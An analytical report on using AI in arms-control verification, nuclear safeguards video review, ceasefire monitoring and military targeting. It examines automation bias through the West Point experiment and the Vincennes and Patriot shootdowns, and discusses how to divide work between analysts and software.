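Inspectors would also need a fairly precise location. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction. The two locations that the organisation published for June 2020 are about 59 kilometres apart, so one inspection could not cover both. Better software could help by narrowing the location, even if it could not determine the cause.

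### Reviewing video from nuclear plants

Nuclear safeguards are meant to show that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps its own cameras in many plants and uses seals, along with digital signatures on the data, to reveal tampering. A camera above a pool of used reactor fuel takes pictures often enough that nobody should be able to remove a fuel container between shots.

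An inspector then has to go through the pictures and check, for each relevant movement, whether the plant's operator declared it and whether the records match. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes this as slow work that demands intense focus. It resembles the long watches in which people's attention fades.

Older review software selects pictures in which part of the scene has changed. It catches moving containers, but also workers, shadows and unloaded cranes. Deep learning can be more selective because it can recognise the objects that matter. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues explored this approach in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (2021), a joint project of the IAEA and two US laboratories. Plants look very different from one another, so a model trained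 in one may fail in another. One remedy is to train a small separate model for each camera.

A different approach does not need examples of cheating, which are extremely rare. *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) describes software from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that learned only from normal activity and flags departures from it. Sandia has passed the software to the IAEA. Its weakness is that it may flag harmless activity, such as a painter with a ladder, and miss prohibited activity, since a state that wanted to divert fuel would try to make the removal look like a routine transfer.

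#### The 98% figure

The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that a new tool cuts the number of events for manual review by 98% "while still spotting everything that matters". Euratom, the European Union's own safeguards system, is now deploying the tool.

The 98% is the share of events the tool removes. Its recall, the share of relevant movements it keeps, depends on how many relevant movements are among the 9,800 events the inspector no longer sees. To measure recall, testers would need footage in which people have already identified every relevant movement, preferably including some staged diversions. If the tool found all 50 relevant movements in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 movements without a miss.

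Inspectors also miss things, so an imperfect tool can still be an improvement. A fair test would give the same footage to inspectors with and without the tool and compare both sets of results with an agreed answer key. The Joint Research Centre's 98% figure does not come from such a test.

The software screens the footage, and an inspector is responsible for deciding whether a movement matches the state's declaration. The IAEA then combines the footage with other evidence to reach a conclusion about the state as a whole. If inspectors report non-compliance, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides how to respond and can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

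The IAEA estimates that a state might be able to make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so a missed diversion could be very serious. A false alarm does little harm if an inspector resolves it by checking the records, but a false public accusation could lead to sanctions or cause the state to stop cooperating.

### What satellites cannot replace

The IAEA also uses commercial satellite images to check declarations, plan inspections and look for undeclared sites. Change detection can direct an analyst to a new building or fresh digging. The analyst then has to judge whether the building has a nuclear purpose, which is seldom clear from an image of its roof.

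In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, which the United States later said was a secret reactor. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles that didn't match Syria's declared stocks. Syria claimed the particles came from Israeli bombs. The agency considered this unlikely, and in 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Its board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions.

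Images had shown the building before and after the attack, but the agency needed access to collect samples and had to wait for Syria's explanation before assessing it. Even with this evidence, half the board did not vote for the finding.

After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, IAEA inspectors could not return to the damaged enrichment plants. Before the attacks, the agency had estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In November 2025, it told its board that it could no longer verify that stock. Satellites could photograph craters, tunnel entrances and lorries, but even with better image recognition they could not have weighed uranium inside a container.

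### Monitoring a ceasefire

Ceasefire monitors have less time than nuclear inspectors. One exchange of fire can lead to another within minutes, and each side will usually accuse the other of starting it.

From March 2014 to March 2022, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran a mission of unarmed civilian monitors in Ukraine. They patrolled mostly by day, and mines or armed men often kept them off the roads. In April 2017, an explosion, probably caused by a mine, destroyed one of their vehicles and killed a paramedic. Long-range drones and fixed cameras let the mission watch at night and in places that were too dangerous to visit. This equipment mainly expanded what the mission could observe, while people still did most of the interpretation.

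Some rules in the Minsk agreements suited remote monitoring, such as the requirement that both sides pull heavy weapons back behind set lines. A clear drone picture of a howitzer, with its coordinates, could therefore provide much of the evidence for a violation. Software could do much of this checking by classifying the weapon and comparing its position with the line. A person would still have to consider exceptions, such as storage sites where weapons were allowed.

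Establishing who had fired was harder. A camera might record a flash and an explosion without showing where the shell came from. Monitors inspected craters to estimate the direction of fire and spoke to residents and hospital staff to confirm casualties. This work depended on access and on whether witnesses were willing to talk.

The totals were also hard to interpret because they depended on how much the monitors could see and hear. The mission recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017, counting each explosion or burst of fire as one. Suppose monitors detect 30% of 1,000 explosions one month, and new cameras let them detect 50% of 800 explosions the next. The recorded number would rise from 300 to 400 even though the fighting had eased. Software that counted flashes automatically could make this worse unless the mission reported the change in coverage alongside the total.

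The mission's public reports mostly described what its monitors and sensors had observed, and left accusations to governments. In October 2018, the mission lost a long-range drone that had been following a convoy at night near the Russian border and had spotted a surface-to-air missile system. The mission reported the circumstances, while France and Germany publicly held Russia and the separatists it backed responsible.

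A missed violation can leave preparations for an attack undetected, and a false accusation can provoke retaliation or cause the monitors to lose access. The OSCE mission needed the agreement of all 57 member states, including Russia, and closed after Russia refused to extend the mission's mandate.

The United States set up a coordination centre in southern Israel and flew surveillance drones over Gaza to monitor the ceasefire of October 2025. On 31 October, a drone filmed men taking over an aid lorry. US Central Command published the video and described the men as suspected Hamas operatives, which the Hamas-run authorities denied. The video was good evidence that the men had taken the lorry but much weaker evidence of whom they worked for, and viewers could not check any other information the United States had.

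In January 2026, Ukraine's European allies endorsed a proposed US-led system to monitor any ceasefire with Russia. Such a system could probably watch the front far more closely than the OSCE did. But if one government controls the sensors and software, the side it accuses can easily dismiss the findings.

### How much inspectorates could automate

The main argument for more automation is that analysts have too much work. Qorbani and colleagues found that the number of signals the test-ban analysts handle had grown much faster than the number of analysts. At least 20% of the work exceeded the team's capacity, which often meant bringing in two outside helpers. Better automatic event lists would let the same analysts spend less time rejecting false events and more time on doubtful ones.

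Automation could give inspectors more time for work that needs a person on site. *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections* (2024) proposes using AI during visits to free inspectors for "the uniquely human component of inspections". With less video to review, inspectors would have more time to ask why a door has moved, or to notice that an operator's answer does not fit the records. The IAEA reports that AI is already making its review of surveillance footage more efficient.

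The main objection to using neural networks in verification is that other states cannot examine how a network reached its answer. This matters less when the software only finds the evidence. If it flags a picture of an undeclared fuel container, diplomats can check the picture against the declaration themselves.

The objection is harder to answer when the software finds nothing. Most safeguards conclusions are reassuring and rest partly on footage in which nobody reported a problem. If software has discarded 98% of the events, other states have to trust that none of them showed a diversion. They might accept this from an inspectorate that regularly tested the software with staged diversions and published the share it detected.

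A state under investigation may distrust a program developed in an American laboratory, especially if it cannot test whether the program judges its plants by the same standard as other states' plants. Publishing the model would let states test it, but it would also let a state that was cheating practise until the software no longer detected its violations. An independent panel could test the model in private, but the state under investigation would then have to trust the panel.

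The test-ban treaty avoids much of this difficulty by giving all members equal access to the raw data as well as the finished bulletin. A state can apply its own software and reach its own conclusion. Safeguards inspectors cannot share their video so freely, because it may reveal commercial secrets or weaknesses in a plant's security.

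## How people judge a machine's answer

The analysts who review possible nuclear tests reject nearly half of the events their software proposes. They can do so with some confidence because they have the raw signals from every station. Many military reviewers have less evidence and less time, and may trust their software too much or too little.

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as accepting the label "launcher" for a lorry, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst who examines only the boxes that the software has drawn on a satellite image risks an error of omission.

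People show algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's correct advice in favour of a worse judgement, which can happen after they see the machine make a mistake. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable.

The same person can both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as friendly or hostile and gets 90 right. A reviewer corrects six of the ten mistakes and accepts the other four, but also changes nine of the correct labels. That leaves 13 wrong labels, three more than the software made alone. Telling this reviewer to trust the software more might prevent some of the nine wrong changes, but it would probably also prevent some of the six corrections. The reviewer needs to get better at telling which labels are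 wrong.

Accepting a wrong label can also be reasonable. If a reviewer has only a blurred image and knows that the software is right 90% of the time, accepting its label is the reviewer's best choice. To show automation bias, researchers therefore have to find out what people would have decided without the label.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports such an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compares the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or under and had some university education.

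Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first practised on five pictures, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten test pictures. Five were easier and showed enough to work out the answer, but in the five harder ones one of the features was completely hidden.

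After giving a first answer, the participant usually saw advice from a supposed team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep or change the answer. In about one round in nine, there was no advice and no chance to revise. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing both. They made the advice right or wrong at random, so even the supposedly well-tested AI was right only about half the time.

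The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice:

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct, as a share of all these rounds | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

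The rates of 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public understate the risk of following wrong advice because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are about twice as high, at 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates come from a model of 870 such rounds that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI.

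Even the adjusted rates probably include rounds in which the participant had no right answer to give up, because their first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. In both groups, the chance that someone with a right answer gives it up after wrong advice is therefore likely to be higher than the adjusted rate.

The 45% figures may not be a good measure of algorithm aversion, although Kahn and her co-authors treat them as one and conclude that both groups were equally averse. The cadets' 229 rejections of correct advice probably include cases where a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Only about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds can have had correct advice, so 229 true rejections would mean that they turned down almost 90% of it.

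If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, a rough calculation gives about 199 agreements among the 229 supposed rejections. The other 30 would be real rejections, about half of the roughly 59 rounds in which correct advice could have helped. The public scored 52% during practice, and the same calculation gives them a rejection rate of about 80%. Both estimates depend heavily on the assumed accuracy of the first answers, but the cadets may have been much less averse to the machine's advice than the public, despite the nearly identical reported figures.

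It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their model, neither background in AI nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict this either, although the cadets were better at the task and the public scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. West Point also selects its students and is a single American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries.

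The task was much simpler than confirming a real target, and no lives depended on the answer. Cadets also have far less experience than serving officers. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. That familiarity probably affected attitudes to AI more than the ability to recognise a wing.

The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could act. It therefore provides little evidence about the kind of overreliance that officials reported after the Minab strike, in which some users had expected Maven to flag an outdated record and it did not.

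### Does knowing more about AI help?

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They scored each person's background in AI using quiz questions, the person's exposure to the subject, and their experience with programming and AI applications. They measured how often people changed their answers after receiving AI advice.

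People with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Such people may know enough about AI to be impressed by it but too little to recognise its limits.

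The AI was sometimes right, however, so switching was not always a mistake. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. Those with more background seem to have been better at choosing when to follow the advice.

Only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the fall to 16% is less certain than the rise before it. The study also compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. It suggests, but does not prove, that a short introductory course could make soldiers rely on AI more before they learn when to doubt it.

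### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, displays the results and controls the ship's missiles. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield for both military and civilian aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and the crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend.

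The crew first mistook the airliner for an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a query with a code, and the airliner was sending a civilian one. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground and wrongly attributed it to the airliner. The civilian code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft were known to use both types. A sailor also checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight was late.

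The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found from the ship's recordings that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. As it approached, however, the crew reported that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might. The operator who reported the descent should have had the correct altitude on his own screen. The captain's air-defence adviser said he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues, and he passed the report on without checking the screen in front of him.

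The crew failed to use correct machine data, but this only loosely fits the definition of algorithm aversion. They believed one another's reports, and the investigation did not find that anyone had read the correct altitude and decided that the computer was wrong. Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that people who expected an attack may have rejected or misread information that did not fit.

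Some later accounts overstate what Aegis established about the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues (2024) write that it identified the aircraft as civilian, and the West Point paper makes a similar claim. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 1988 that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Aegis had the correct altitude and the civilian code, but people had to work out what they meant.

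Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not settled the decision by itself, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

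*Machine Failing* traces the accident further back, to how the Navy bought and designed Aegis. The display gave altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings over time during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pushed unsuccessfully for an indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written software requirements and then met the designers once, for a few hours. The large screen that the captain watched could not display altitude at all, and Crowe's review also recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on it.

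Aegis may even have given the crew a correct reading for the wrong aircraft. According to one reconstruction, the system changed the airliner's track number without alerting them and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have learned that the American aircraft was descending. If this happened, the crew's mistake was closer to automation bias than to aversion. Alternatively, they may have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

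### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can track, classify and fire at targets automatically while a person supervises. In March 2003, at the start of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the battery fired, killing both men in the jet. About ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

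Accounts differ on what people did in those moments. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a report that the operator in the F/A-18 case approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That would be a clear error of commission. Breaking Defense reports that the launchers were on standby while the system remained in automatic mode. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, meaning that they should prepare to fire, but this reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired. In that version, the soldiers misunderstood what the order would do. In both accounts, nobody properly checked the classification before the launch.

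The low base rate of missiles made the Patriot system's warnings much less reliable than its designers had assumed. Breaking Defense reports that much of the software came from an earlier programme to stop nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Over Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks. Not every sortie passed a Patriot battery, but if the system had mistaken even one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles and at most nine real ones, so at most 18% of its missile warnings would have been correct.

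The Army had also encouraged crews to defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues (2024) describe official guidance that made automatic engagement the default, and training that stressed rote drills over judgement. The system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. The Navy, by contrast, had several sailors help identify each radar track on Aegis, a system with similar automatic functions. This did not prevent the *Vincennes* disaster, so giving people more of the work is a poor safeguard if they don't check the data.

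The crew that shot down the Tornado also had little information to check the machine's answer against. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it lacked a wider view of the airspace. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly failed too. Even a sceptical crew might not have found the mistake within a minute.

*Machine Failing*'s argument about design and procurement is particularly strong for the Patriot. Testers had already found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught operators about it. Exercises had also exposed faults in the friend-or-foe system. When Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, they could produce a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, which may have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. More experienced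 operators might have trusted the system less, but they could not have repaired the software during the war.

The argument is somewhat weaker for the *Vincennes*, where the people who needed the correct altitude had it on their screens. A better display would probably have helped, but so would checking the existing one.

The Army later required crews to use manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, but they still usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The choice of mode depends on how the system or its operators classify the object, so crews may still engage an aircraft automatically if it is misclassified as one of these missiles. The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot had misclassified their aircraft in this way.

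### Training

Training has to teach people when a particular system fails and what they can check it against. A general lesson to trust machines less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it could have made the *Vincennes* crew even less likely to consult their screens. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent 35 years working on the Patriot, argues that operators need more expertise as systems become more automated, because they must understand a complex system well enough to step in. Breaking Defense reports that the Army has expanded Patriot training since 2003, though not enough to satisfy Hawley.

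Practice also has to resemble the job. Major General Michael Vane described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". A drill in which targets appear every few minutes prepares soldiers for the panic but not for the long wait. If the machine is right in every drill, the crew also learns that checking its answers is a waste of time.

The evidence that training helps is only suggestive. The West Point experiment compared two groups that differed in many ways, rather than testing the effect of a course. The Patriot investigations examined soldiers doing their own jobs and linked poor training to uncritical reliance on the system, but they could not show how the same crews would have acted with better training. Training intelligence analysts to recognise AI-generated photographs improved their accuracy, but spotting a fake is a different skill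 from judging a machine's advice.

### Stating how reliable the machine is

Telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested can change their behaviour. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told testing was still under way. (The paper's summary table puts the cadets' overall switching rate about twice as high as these figures imply, so the ratio is more reliable than the exact percentages.) In the comparable public sample, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). In the full nine-country sample, people followed advisers more when they were described as well tested.

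Kahn and her co-authors see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, which is reasonable given the wording, since people should listen more to a tested adviser. But the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so the experiment shows that a label can increase reliance even when it does not reflect accuracy. The participants in both experiments were cadets and members of the public, so neither experiment provides evidence from people doing their own jobs.

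A truthful label can also lead to errors. Kahn and colleagues (2026) cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. People may check less when they seldom find a mistake. A label would probably be more useful if it gave the system's accuracy in the current conditions, since an overall figure for Maven would have misled anyone who used it in snow.

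### Explaining the answer

An explanation might help a reviewer spot a bad answer by showing, for example, which part of an image led the software to report a tank. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of AI systems that assist people with analysis and decisions, and found conflicting results. In some studies, showing users evidence against a recommendation made them think about it for longer. In another, the extra evidence had no such benefit and may only have added to their mental workload.

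Some studies found that model cards, which describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use, reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. NGA already produces model cards for the models it accredits, so it would be worth testing whether the cards help its own analysts.

Some evidence on explanations comes from professionals working in their own fields, such as doctors. But studies of domain experts have reached different conclusions about whether experts show automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche say that too few studies test the people who would use the system, and that many describe the task too poorly to compare results. They also report that experts rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can often judge the raw data themselves, and more on information about how the model works overall.

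This fits the two accidents. A Patriot operator might have gained more from knowing that the system sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles than from a list of reasons for one classification. The crew of the *Vincennes* already had more information than they could handle, so adding more could have made matters worse. They needed one fact, that the aircraft was climbing, displayed where the captain would see it.

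A convincing explanation can be false, as when GPT-4o mistook a tank for a boat. An explanation therefore helps only if the reviewer can check it against the image or another source.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Their first answer would then be independent of the machine, and any disagreement would show which cases need a closer look. An organisation could also measure whether reviewers' answers get better or worse after they see the machine's.

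Neither the West Point experiment nor the nine-country study tested whether answering first helps, because all participants answered before seeing any advice. The public still followed the AI's advice in about 18% of the rounds where it was wrong, so answering first does not prevent automation bias. It could also encourage aversion, because people may defend an answer once they have given it. Comparing the two orders would require professionals to judge the same cases under the same time limits.

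Asking people to answer before they see the machine's answer takes time and requires them to see the evidence, which limits where it can be used. A Patriot crew with one minute might be able to quickly judge an aircraft's speed and course. An analyst who receives only the image tiles that software has flagged can judge those independently, but has no chance to judge the rest.

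## Designing who does what

An analyst who sees only the tiles that software has flagged does so because someone designed the system that way. The designer could instead have shown the analyst every tile and used the software to check the analyst's work. Psychologists and engineers have argued about how to make such choices since 1951.

### Fitts's list and the objection to it

The usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), in which ten American psychologists compared people with the machines of the time. They judged people better at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, working out general rules from examples, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine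 tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

Part of the list is now out of date. Neural networks can recognise patterns and learn from examples, two abilities listed as human strengths in 1951. The report itself warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

The Fitts report's advice on supervision has lasted better. It advised against having people watch an automatic system and take over when it failed. People become inattentive when little happens, and they cannot make good decisions in an emergency unless they have already been following the situation. The report proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of air. A surveillance system could similarly block a proposed target that matches an entry on the no-strike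 list until someone resolves the conflict.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why assigning each task to the human or machine that does it better is not enough. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may not form a sensible job. The operator also gets less practice and loses skill, although handling a failure would require more skill than usual. And if the computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

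Suppose an analyst correctly judges 99% of easy images and 70% of hard ones, and nine images in ten are easy. The analyst's overall accuracy is about 96%. If software takes over the easy images, the analyst's accuracy falls to 70%, even though the analyst is no worse at the job. The work is also more tiring, and the analyst no longer sees the ordinary scenes that make unusual ones easier to recognise.

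Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, and her argument rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Others have rejected the list altogether. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, describe critics who call it a myth that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Fitts later called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

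De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the Fitts list, because it captures the main reason for automating a task, which is that the machine does it better. Engineers can seldom use theories that stress cooperation between people and machines to decide whether to automate a particular task. The list is therefore a reasonable first draft, but the designer also has to consider whether anyone could do the remaining job well for a whole shift.

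### Setting the level of automation for each function

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed choosing a level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They built on a ten-level scale from 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has limited time to veto the action, at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores people. Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop, and levels 6 and 7 roughly to a human on the loop.

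Imagine a post with a radar and a long-range camera overlooking a closed border. Its designers might divide the work like this:

| Function | What the software does | What the operator does | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Points the camera at each radar contact | Redirects the camera if necessary | High |
| Analysing | Tracks the contact and labels it a person, vehicle or animal | Checks the label against the picture | High |
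| Deciding | Suggests reporting, watching or ignoring it | Chooses | Low |
| Acting | Drafts a report and sends it once approved | Approves or changes the report | Medium |

This follows the original recommendation. As *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues) describes it, information gathering and analysis can be highly automated, but people should keep more control over high-risk decisions and actions. If the post also had a gun, its designers could keep the automation of firing low without making the operator steer the camera by hand.

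However, the four functions are less separate than they appear in the table. If the software points the camera at a herd of goats while three men cross elsewhere, the operator may never get to decide what to do about the men.

The scheme is also a weak guide to how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critique that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. It works better for planning. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, extended it for interviews in which 13 experts from a drone manufacturer discussed how to divide each task on a list between people and automation. The interviews made the experts' assumptions explicit but could not show whether the resulting design would work.

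### Four ways to combine two judgements

When software and people will both judge the same kind of image, the order in which they work matters a great deal.

| Workflow | Human effort | What it misses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine screens, person confirms | Low | Targets the machine did not flag | Large searches with high-recall software |
| Person judges first, machine checks | High | Targets that both miss | Few cases with serious consequences |
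| Both judge separately, a third party settles disagreements | Highest | Mistakes that both make | Important cases with doubtful evidence |
| Machine settles clear cases and refers the rest | Lowest | The machine's confident mistakes | Many routine cases in familiar conditions |

The Missouri search for missile sites and the earlier example of 50 launchers in 100,000 tiles both used the first workflow. In the launcher example, the reviewer looked at about 1,045 tiles. Having a person judge every tile first would take almost a hundred times as many looks, but would give the agency a chance to find the five launchers the software missed.

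The second workflow is practical when cases are few, such as a final check before a strike. It also resembles the arrangement Fitts and his co-authors wanted, in which machines monitor people. An organisation can add it after the first workflow, as the test-ban analysts do when they finish their standard list and then use NET-VISA to look for events they missed.

When two judges work separately, frequent disagreement can be a good sign. Suppose a person and a program each misjudge 10% of images in a yes-or-no task, and the images they disagree about go to a third party, such as another analyst or a different sensor. If the person's and the program's mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 18% of the images and make the same mistake on 1%. If the person also makes half of the program's mistakes, they disagree about only 10% but make the same mistake on 5%. The second pair looks more reliable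 and sends less work to the third party, but five times as many of its errors go unexamined.

The fourth workflow saves little work when targets are rare. If the agency searching for launchers let the software accept its most certain detections, the software could remove at most the 45 real launchers from the reviewer's queue. About 1,000 false reports would remain, so the reviewer's work would fall by at most about 4%. Letting the software discard empty tiles saves much more, and the first workflow already does this.

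Automatic acceptance is more useful when clear positive cases, such as ordinary cars on a motorway, are common. It depends on calibrated confidence scores, so an agency should send reviewers a random sample of the cases the software has settled. Otherwise, the agency will not find out when the calibration fails.

### When the machine reports more than people can check

Suppose software produces 1,000 detections an hour. Ten reviewers who spend a minute on each can check 600 an hour, leaving 400 unchecked. Seventeen reviewers could keep up if they took almost no breaks.

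Assume that 100 of the 1,000 detections are real and that the unchecked 400 are a random selection, so 40 of those are real. As in the launcher example, reviewers accept 95% of real targets and 5% of false ones. The results for the first hour depend on what happens to the other 400:

| What happens to the other 400 | Real targets accepted | False targets accepted | Real targets left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
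| Dropped | 57 | 27 | 40, lost |
| Delayed | 57 | 27 | 40, waiting |
| Accepted automatically | 97 | 387 | 40, accepted |

Dropping detections makes recall depend on how many arrive in a given hour. An opponent could exploit this by setting out decoys, because each extra false report could push a real one out of the queue. Dropping the lowest-scoring detections would usually lose fewer real targets than dropping detections at random, but the losses might include unfamiliar or camouflaged equipment. Raising the threshold in advance has a similar effect, but testers can estimate the loss before anyone relies on the system.

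Delaying review creates a backlog. If detections keep arriving at the same rate, the backlog reaches 3,200 after eight hours, and a new detection then waits five hours and 20 minutes for review. A mobile launcher may have left by then. If the rush lasts only eight hours and nothing new arrives afterwards, the reviewers can clear the backlog in the same five hours and 20 minutes, a delay that a treaty inspectorate may accept. If detections arrive at this rate around the clock, the reviewers never catch up. If they check the newest detections first, they review those promptly but may never get to the older ones, which has the same effect as dropping them.

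Automatically accepting the 400 unchecked reports finds the most real targets, but four in five of all accepted reports are then false, compared with about one in three if the 400 are dropped. That may be tolerable if acceptance only means pointing another camera there, but the 360 unchecked false reports make it indefensible if acceptance puts a target on a strike list. The system should at least keep checked and unchecked reports visibly separate, so that a commander does not assume someone has reviewed them all.

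### How many vehicles one person can supervise

A simple formula gives an upper limit on the number of drones or other vehicles that one person can supervise:

time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes + 1

Suppose a drone can be left alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. While it flies alone, the operator has time to attend to four others, so the limit is 12 ÷ 3 + 1, or five drones. With five, the operator works without a pause, spending three minutes of every 15 on each drone.

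Real limits are lower because the operator needs time to remember what each drone was doing. If this adds a minute to each intervention, the limit falls to four. The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If jamming affects all five at once, the last one waits 12 minutes while the operator deals with the others.

How long an operator can leave a drone alone also depends on the task. A modern drone may fly for an hour without help, but if a person has to watch its video for vehicles, they cannot look away for even a minute. Software that searches the video can remove that limit, unlike a better autopilot, but the operator then depends on the software not missing vehicles.

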